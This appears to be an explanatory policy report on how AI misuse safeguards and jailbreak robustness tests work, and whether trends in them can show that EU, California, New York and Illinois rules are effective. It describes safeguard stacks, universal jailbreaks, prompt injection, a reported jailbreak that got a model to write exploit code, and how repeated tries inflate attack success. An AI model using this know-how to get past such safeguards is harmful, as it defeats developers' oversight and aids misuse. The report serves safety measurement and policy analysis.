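# Safeguard robustness trends as evidence for or against AI misuse rules

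## What are misuse safeguards, and why measure them to judge a rule?

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers put on their models to stop people from using them to do serious harm. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone asks a model for help making a chemical or biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. It does not include accidents or damage that a model causes without anyone asking for it. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a single model can answer technical questions in many fields at a level a beginner can follow.

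Honest users want much of the same help as people who intend harm. A security engineer looks for the same flaws as an intruder, and a vaccine laboratory works with organisms that a terrorist might want. Developers therefore try to sort requests instead of blocking whole subjects, and they mistakenly refuse some honest requests and allow some harmful ones.

Lawmakers in several places have begun to expect these safeguards to hold. It is hard to observe whether such a rule prevents harm, but people have tested how well the safeguards of successive models withstand attack. Whether those tests are evidence about the rule depends partly on what the testers are attacking.

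### The layers of a safeguard stack

Large commercial models usually have several layers of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image from accident research. Each slice has holes, but misuse gets through only where the holes line up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a family of three models in July 2026, describes each layer of one such stack.

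The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of prohibited requests until it declines them, and on similar but harmless requests so that it does not decline too much. An attacker who finds a wording that the training did not cover may still get an answer. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from the classifiers that sit around the model, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input. This separation matters because, in the cheese picture, extra slices add little protection if they all have holes in the same place.

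Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers as AI systems that accompany the main model and detect and block dangerous uses. Sharma and colleagues at the company built two. An input classifier scores the user's prompt. An output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. To train both, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. When a new threat appears, they can amend the list and generate new examples.

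A classifier that scores the answer separately can miss harmful answers, since some look innocent until one reads the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. A classifier large enough to do this well takes a lot of compute to run on every conversation, so they arranged the checks in stages. A classifier that needs less compute screens everything and passes whatever looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate one. Because the first stage only escalates and never refuses, its designers can let it raise many false alarms.

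The cheapest of these detectors reads no text at all. While a language model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, and a detector can reuse them. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of internal values at token $t$, $W$ holds weights learned from labelled examples, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so $p_t$ is an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise one odd score could cause a whole harmless answer to be flagged as harmful.

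OpenAI uses detectors of this type, which it calls activation classifiers, on the two more capable GPT-5.6 models. When the internal signals suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. All three models also have a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

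Unlike the layers described so far, which act on single conversations, account monitoring acts on users. An account that repeatedly sets off the detectors may go to automated review and sometimes to a human, after which OpenAI can put it under tighter blocking, limit its access to sensitive capabilities, or ban it. A ban does little if the user can quickly open another account, so the hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, checks users' identities. It also reports the gravest cases to law enforcement and releases a daily update that patches newly found holes.

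OpenAI runs separate access programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations. Verified members can get help that the default settings would block, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories. Because defenders can get help through these programmes, the developer can make the default settings stricter for everyone else without denying them that help.

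A developer chooses how strict its safeguards are and can change them at any time. In one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues tuned their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They could have blocked more attacks if they had accepted wrongly refusing more users. A robustness result therefore applies to a model with a specific safeguard configuration on a specific date, and the same model may be harder or easier to attack a month later.

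Nearly all of this also assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can switch off the surrounding classifiers and cheaply train the model to stop refusing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The developer also can't patch copies already on other people's machines.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

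A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are much more useful to an attacker than others. One may produce a single rude or mildly dangerous reply and never work again. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all prohibited requests in a domain such as biological weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the AI Security Institute, Davies compares it to a recipe that someone can reuse to get accurate harmful information.

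Testing teams interpret "most or all" differently. Sharma and colleagues require reliable success on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, with detailed and specific answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition a year later but paraphrase it as "a majority". Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require a procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give, and the procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. One team can therefore truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even if an attack found in its test would have counted as one in another team's.

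By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, by its own definition, in every system it had tested. So far, improving safeguards has therefore meant making jailbreaks harder to find or use, without eliminating them.

Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because serious harm takes many answers. Sharma and colleagues name three conditions for a model to give a non-expert something like expert ability. Its information must be reliably accurate, since a novice cannot check it. It must help with the great majority of the separate questions that come up along the way. Its answers must be more detailed and specific than a general textbook. A jailbreak that works on one question meets perhaps only the last condition. OpenAI reasons similarly that someone trying to produce a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many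 steps, and that frequent refusals or bans would get in the way.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about cyberattacks. It says that useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". That depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the safeguards have a 50% chance of blocking each attempt at a step. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the task takes 20 attempts on average, and doubling the number of steps doubles the number of attempts. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, the average is 2,046 attempts, and each extra step roughly doubles it. Effort therefore grows exponentially only if failure sets the attacker back far enough, which account bans could do. Neither calculation holds for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who gets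 through one step with it can expect to get through most of the others.

The industry has started to build this distinction into its own grading schemes. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gained, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. A jailbreak that works for only one action or target scores zero for breadth. To score three, a jailbreak must work, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the scores yet.

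### From a rule to a harm

A misuse rule is a law, binding code or enforceable duty meant to make developers prevent harmful use of their models. The most direct way to judge one would be to count harms before and after it took effect, but the worst harms are too rare for this to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of catastrophe would happen on average once every 20 years without a rule, and that a good rule would halve that rate. The chance of seeing no such catastrophe in five years would be about 78% without the rule and 88% with it, so five years without one would be almost as likely under a useless rule as under a good one. Waiting longer would provide more evidence, but the models, the attackers and probably the rule would change in the meantime, and some of that evidence would come from actual catastrophes.

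That leaves quantities that respond sooner. Doctors similarly track blood pressure in place of strokes, accepting the risk that blood pressure may change while the rate of strokes does not. For misuse rules, the causal chain runs from the rule to more developer effort on safeguards, then to stronger safeguards, more attackers failing or giving up, and finally less harm. Robustness tests measure the middle of this chain and give no direct information about either end.

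There is some evidence that developers' efforts make safeguards stronger. Davies attributes the improvement his team has seen mainly to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers, and much less to models becoming more capable in general. This supports using robustness to judge a rule, because if safeguards improved on their own as models got smarter, a rising trend would not be evidence of anything developers had done. But companies could have invested for many reasons, and his attribution doesn't explain why they did.

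For the later steps, Clymer and colleagues have worked out an explicit model. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. The hypothetical developer has a red team, people whose job is to attack the system with permission, try to get harmful requests answered, and records how many requests each member gets through after how many hours. A separate estimate covers the time that account bans would add. The developer then asks how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, and how much time novices are willing to spend. In simplified notation,

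$$R = N \int w(t)\,S(t)\,dt$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $w(t)$ describes how many of the attackers would spend time $t$ before giving up, $S(t)$ is the chance of success after that time, and $R$ is the expected number of successes. Safeguards work by lowering $S(t)$, since hours spent on getting around them are hours lost to the project. The developer calculates the risk for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is what the model adds.

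The formula implies that each extra hour the red team needs to break a safeguard does not prevent a fixed amount of harm. Ten more hours may deter someone who had set aside a weekend for jailbreaking but have little effect on someone prepared to work for a year. Converting hours into risk requires $w(t)$, which describes the patience of people nobody can survey, and Clymer and colleagues use expert judgement for inputs of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise acknowledges that red teaming can quantify how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that a model that complies with a harmful request may still give information that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

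### Three measures and two questions

Published tests report robustness in three main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the safeguards fail under a stated test. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, also publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that gives each model's chance of a break within one attempt. Bug bounty results show what outsiders found when a developer offered them money for a defined kind of failure. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Expert hours to a universal jailbreak measure how long a skilled red team works before it finds one. Davies uses this measure but calls it "pretty rough".

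All three depend on the attacker as well as on the safeguard. OpenAI, for instance, gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 live feedback from its classifiers. A real attacker would not have that feedback, and a red team that has it should find holes sooner than one that doesn't. A newer model may score better because its safeguards are stronger, or because its testers had less access, less time or older techniques. The first step with any apparent improvement is therefore to check whether the trend is real.

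Even if safeguards improve after a rule takes effect, the rule may not be the cause. Developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, and some were doing so under their own policies. Sharma and colleagues note that they worked on classifiers as part of the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. To credit a law with a later improvement, one would have to show that the developer did something it would not otherwise have done.

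## What do current rules require of safeguards, and since when?

Four laws set safety duties for developers of the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. None sets a numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of expert hours. The EU rules call for safeguards that withstand attack, but each developer makes its own case for how much resistance is enough. The state laws mainly require large developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

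### The EU rules

The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It doesn't specify how much effort testers must make or which weaknesses a model must be free of.

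The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission's AI Office published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, it is meant to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

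Measure 5.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack trains the model further so that it stops refusing. Developers must also take into account how they release the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers that users can switch off, so it presumably has to do more to comply than a company that runs its model on its own servers.

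What counts as "sufficiently" depends on the developer's judgement under Measure 4.1. The developer defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly by the model's capabilities, and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, partly in case people get around its safeguards. Weak safeguards may therefore be enough for a model with little knowledge of pathogens but inadequate for a more capable successor, even if attackers succeed no more often.

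For model theft, the Code defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar standard for jailbreaks might have required a red team of a stated size to work for a stated time without finding a universal jailbreak. Signatories must instead test their safeguards with techniques that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. That standard gets stricter as the field learns, whereas a fixed success rate would soon refer to outdated attacks. But outsiders can't tell from a test result whether the developer has complied.

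The testing duties are more concrete. Developers must examine whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, which can include a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For one full-time tester that is about 160 hours, including time to design the tests and analyse the results.

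A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be older than the Code. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The first exemption could leave gaps in any series of results, since a company's smaller models are the most likely to qualify.

After release, developers must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, and they may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The Code lists bug bounties as one example of how a developer might monitor a released model, and separately as a way to test the security of the developer's public-facing systems, but it doesn't require a bounty for jailbreaks.

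Researchers outside government may see little of this. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report with all relevant evaluation results, including a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. They generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, after removing whatever would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office could collect a long series of robustness results that nobody else can use to judge the rule.

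### The state laws

California's *SB 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how they apply mitigations, and their approach to using third parties to test those mitigations. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a transparency report with a summary of their risk assessments.

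California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer wrote, so the duty is as strict as the company's wording. If a company has promised that outside experts will attack each new model's biology safeguards before release, the state can check whether they did, but it can check much less if the company has promised only "appropriate safeguards".

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duty of large developers is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The final version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also lets a new office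 in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and that office might later make the requirements more specific.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, but still checks for compliance rather than for a common level of robustness.

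The dates for Illinois's frontier AI law are slightly unclear. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the signing date as 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. Both give 1 January 2027 as the effective date. But according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the duty to publish and follow a framework starts only in 2028. This discrepancy matters more than the one over the signing date because it shifts the law's expected effect by a year.

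A developer can also rewrite its framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer in Illinois must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not need approval for the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A law like Illinois's makes such retreats public but does little to prevent them.

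A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at or above the $500 million threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table lists the dates and duties. "Enforceable from" means the date from which authorities can act, whether or not they have.

| Rule | Adopted | Duties apply from | Enforceable from | Who is covered | What the developer must publish | Level of robustness |
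|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No safeguard results | No number |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | On signing, alongside the Act's duties | Only through the Act | Developers that sign | Summaries of framework and Model Reports, where necessary | "Sufficiently robust"; no number |
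| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties above $500 million revenue | Framework; transparency report for new models | No number; own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Framework and risk documents | No number; own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits, and perhaps frameworks, from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Framework; transparency report; audit report | No number; own framework |

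None of the five texts sets a numerical level for safeguards. The three states' rules bind a developer mainly to its own framework. This is only partly true of the EU's rules, under which a developer also sets its own risk tiers but has a general duty to reduce systemic risk, regardless of what it commits to in its framework.

### Commitments without legal force

Large developers had promised much of this before any of these duties applied. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The last promise is stricter than anything in the state laws, though no authority can enforce it. For these companies, SB 53 largely turned an existing promise into a legal duty, so the existence of their frameworks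 is poor evidence that the law worked.

*Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), announced plans for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, building on the voluntary commitments made in Seoul. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them.

Government testing is voluntary too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order under which developers may give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks under the order. Because the benchmarks are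 classified, outsiders will not be able to use the results to track trends.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It has no legal force. If the companies appoint auditors, they will voluntarily meet part of Illinois's 2028 requirements more than a year early. That would make any effect of the Illinois audits harder to detect.

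### The Fable 5 suspension and the GPT-5.6 preview

The strongest government action on a safeguard so far used export controls rather than any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has the safeguards meant for general release, while Mythos 5 has some of them removed for selected organisations. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

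The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* later reported that researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that less capable models could find the same flaws.

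Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Some people also suspected a political motive because the company was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Still, the way the suspension ended suggests that the safeguards were the reason for it. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI evaluated both the original and the updated safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

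That figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist others. The episode does show a government applying a stricter standard than any of the statutes contain. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before release without finding a universal jailbreak, but according to Anthropic, it was suspended over a single narrow one. The government never published the standard, so other developers could not tell what they would have to achieve to avoid suspension.

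On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. The reports describe concern about what the model could do, particularly in finding software vulnerabilities, and mention no failed safeguard. The limited release is therefore evidence of government control over access, not of weak safeguards. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

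### What each rule should change in the measurements

If the EU rules work, more models with systemic risk should have outside test results from August 2025. Their safeguards should also hold up better against adaptive attacks, and developers that were behind should improve most, since the Code's standard for everyone is the state of the art. The effect might start earlier, because companies could read drafts of the Code before July 2025. If companies respond mainly to the threat of fines, most of the effect should come after August 2026.

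More testing can also make safeguards look worse at first. If a developer doubles the number of outside testers because the Code requires it, they could report more jailbreaks than the year before even if the safeguards haven't changed. To find out whether the safeguards got worse, someone would have to run the same test, with the same effort, before and after the increase in testers.

The first effects of California's law should appear in companies' documents, from January 2026. Safeguards should become more robust only at companies that had promised more than they were doing. A company with a specific and demanding framework might have to strengthen its safeguards, while one with a vague framework could comply without changing anything. Developers below the $500 million threshold are a possible but imperfect comparison group, because they also have less money to spend on safeguards.

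New York's law should add little for companies that already comply with California's, unless the new state office writes stricter rules. Any improvement in January 2027 would also be hard to attribute to New York's law, because the Illinois law takes effect on the same day. The effects of the Illinois audits should be easier to identify. The audits should lead companies to start closing gaps between their frameworks and their practice during 2027, before the first auditors arrive, and published claims about safeguards should match auditors' findings more closely from 2028.

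The federal review scheme should affect cyber safeguards more than biological ones, starting in the summer of 2026. The effect could be longer waits before release or stricter default settings. Stricter settings also refuse more honest users, so robustness figures from this period should be reported with the rate of wrong refusals.

Comparing regulated developers with unregulated ones will be difficult. Crowell & Moring observe that the state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply whenever users in those states can access a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU Code may shape expectations outside Europe.

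Comparing safeguards on different subjects within the same model may work better. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If the EU rules caused an improvement, safeguards against help with such weapons and cyberattacks should have improved more since August 2025 than safeguards against, for example, small-scale fraud. A general advance in safeguard technology would explain an equal improvement across all subjects at least as well as the rules would.

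## Can jailbreak success rates be compared from one release to the next?

A before-and-after test of a misuse rule has to measure robustness the same way at both dates. The attack success rate is the obvious measure to use because developers and outside testers publish it for many models. Rates can be compared across releases if someone runs the same test on both models, but most published rates come from tests that differ in ways that can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

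### What the rate counts

The name suggests that testers divide successful attacks by all attacks. Some do. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of harmful requests for which the attacker succeeded, often after several tries at each. With $n$ requests and $K$ tries at each one, the rate is

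$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{\text{requests with at least one success in } K \text{ tries}}{n}$$

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests ten times and gets exactly one harmful answer for each of 30 requests. The tester can truthfully report a success rate of 30% of requests or 3% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card uses different counts for different tests. It reports the share of attempts that succeed for GPT-Red, an automated attacker, but a "worst-case" rate for its main jailbreak test. The worst-case measure becomes stricter as the attacker gets more tries.

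Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had complied with these requests 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. Many turned out to be harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. On a set like this, a new release that is more willing to answer ordinary questions would look less safe.

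Testers also have to decide whether to attack the bare model or the full system that customers use. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in one test by adding classifiers, without changing the underlying model. If one release is tested bare and a later one is tested with its classifiers, the success rate could drop by that much even if the developer had improved nothing.

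### How repeated tries change the rate

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each try independently has a $p = 2\%$ chance of success, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 18% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 64% of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$. If a developer allowed 50 tries per request for one model and ten for the next, its published success rate could fall from 64% to 18% with no change in the safeguards.

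Chouldechova and colleagues found a larger mismatch in an earlier study of attack methods. Its researchers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they had counted the best of 392 answers per request for their own method and a single answer for the rival. A method with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time.

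Repeated jailbreak attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get through than others. If every request has a 2% chance of getting through on each try, 64% of requests will get through at least once in 50 tries. If 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the average chance per try is still 2%, but only 2% of requests will get through in 50 tries. Any other mix of difficulties with the same average falls between these values, so 64% is an upper limit for an attacker who repeats the same requests. Attackers may do better than that if they learn from each refusal, and will do worse if the developer bans their accounts after ten tries.

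Two releases can have the same single-try success rate and still differ widely against someone who keeps asking, because that rate doesn't show how difficulty is spread across requests. In one experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to small Llama 2 models, an older open-weight family from Meta, and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. When they counted one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings. When they counted the best of 49, it rose under settings that made the model's answers more varied. Those settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded, and a small chance on each try adds up to a large one over 49 tries.

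A success rate of zero on single tries can be misleading because the same request may succeed on a later try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without using any jailbreak. With one try per request, none of their three grading methods counted a success. With 100 tries per request, the strictest method counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at 42%. They tested only small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may differ in current commercial systems, but repeated tries can raise the chance of at least one success in any model whose answers vary.

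### Who decides what counts as a success

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually grade them with software. The simple kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Other testers use a trained classifier, or ask a language model whether the answer is specific and convincing.

Nguyen and colleagues applied all three kinds of grader to attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The phrase matcher counted 96.0% of requests as successes, the classifier 62.7%, and the language model 2.7%. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. The phrase matcher counted these as jailbreaks because the model had not refused.

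No conversion factor can correct for the difference between the graders, because which one counts more successes depends on the attack. For attacks that wrap a request in a fictional scenario, the trained classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave 37.3%. If a developer changes graders between two releases, outsiders can't adjust the old figure to match the new one.

Success rates can also miss a drop in how harmful the answers are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly harmful answers as successes when it reduces human labels to yes or no. By that count, a safeguard that turned every complete answer into a vague one would show no improvement, although the attacker would learn much less.

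Even a fixed grader can distort a trend through its errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

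In their example, two systems both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly judges about 80% of each system's answers. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. They cite an earlier study of real models in which graders often mistook a distinctive but safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

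The same formula implies that grader error hides progress when safeguards are already strong. Suppose a grader correctly flags 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If a new release cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from about 5.9% to 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement would look like noise. More tries make this worse, because each extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

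### The score tables in OpenAI's model cards

Developers publish many of their robustness scores in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has one of the longer series, though it covers prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a tool's output. The person harmed is often the user, so misuse rules are not mainly aimed at these attacks. The series is still useful here because it shows what happens when a test becomes too easy.

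The table gives the share of known attacks that each model resisted. Connectors link the model to outside services. The search and function-calling test uses stronger versions of similar attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | Not given | 0.910 |

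Most of the gain on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By GPT-5.4 the connector score was close to its maximum, but the model still failed to block 30% of attacks on the harder test. A reader who saw only the connector scores would conclude that progress stopped after GPT-5.4. Even a perfect score means only that the model resists attacks OpenAI already knew about.

The jailbreak test in the same card is harder. Its attackers use strategies from OpenAI's internal red teaming, hold multi-turn conversations, and adapt to the model's responses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, performs about as well as GPT-5.5. But it runs the test without the full production safeguards, is still changing how the test works, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". It also expects scores to vary more when the attacker has a larger budget, because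 the model and the grader must then be robust in every scenario.

The flat jailbreak score is therefore weak evidence about the product customers use. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. But a system can block much more activity without being harder for a determined attacker to get around.

OpenAI advises against comparing its disallowed-content scores across system cards because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The same reasons apply to a jailbreak test whose structure is still changing. A chart that takes one number from each card is likely to show changes in the test along with changes in the model.

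Comparisons within one table are better, because OpenAI reruns the older models. However, it uses their latest versions, which can differ from those it first released. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the card, the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 on difficult prompts about violent illegal behaviour, and the version updated in June scored 0.967. The new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959, so it looks better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and slightly worse than the updated one, though OpenAI says the latter difference is not statistically significant.

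Those prompts also favor later models. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, after an earlier set had become too easy. A later model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would tend to score better on the set. To avoid this, a tester would have to choose the prompts without looking at which models fail them.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

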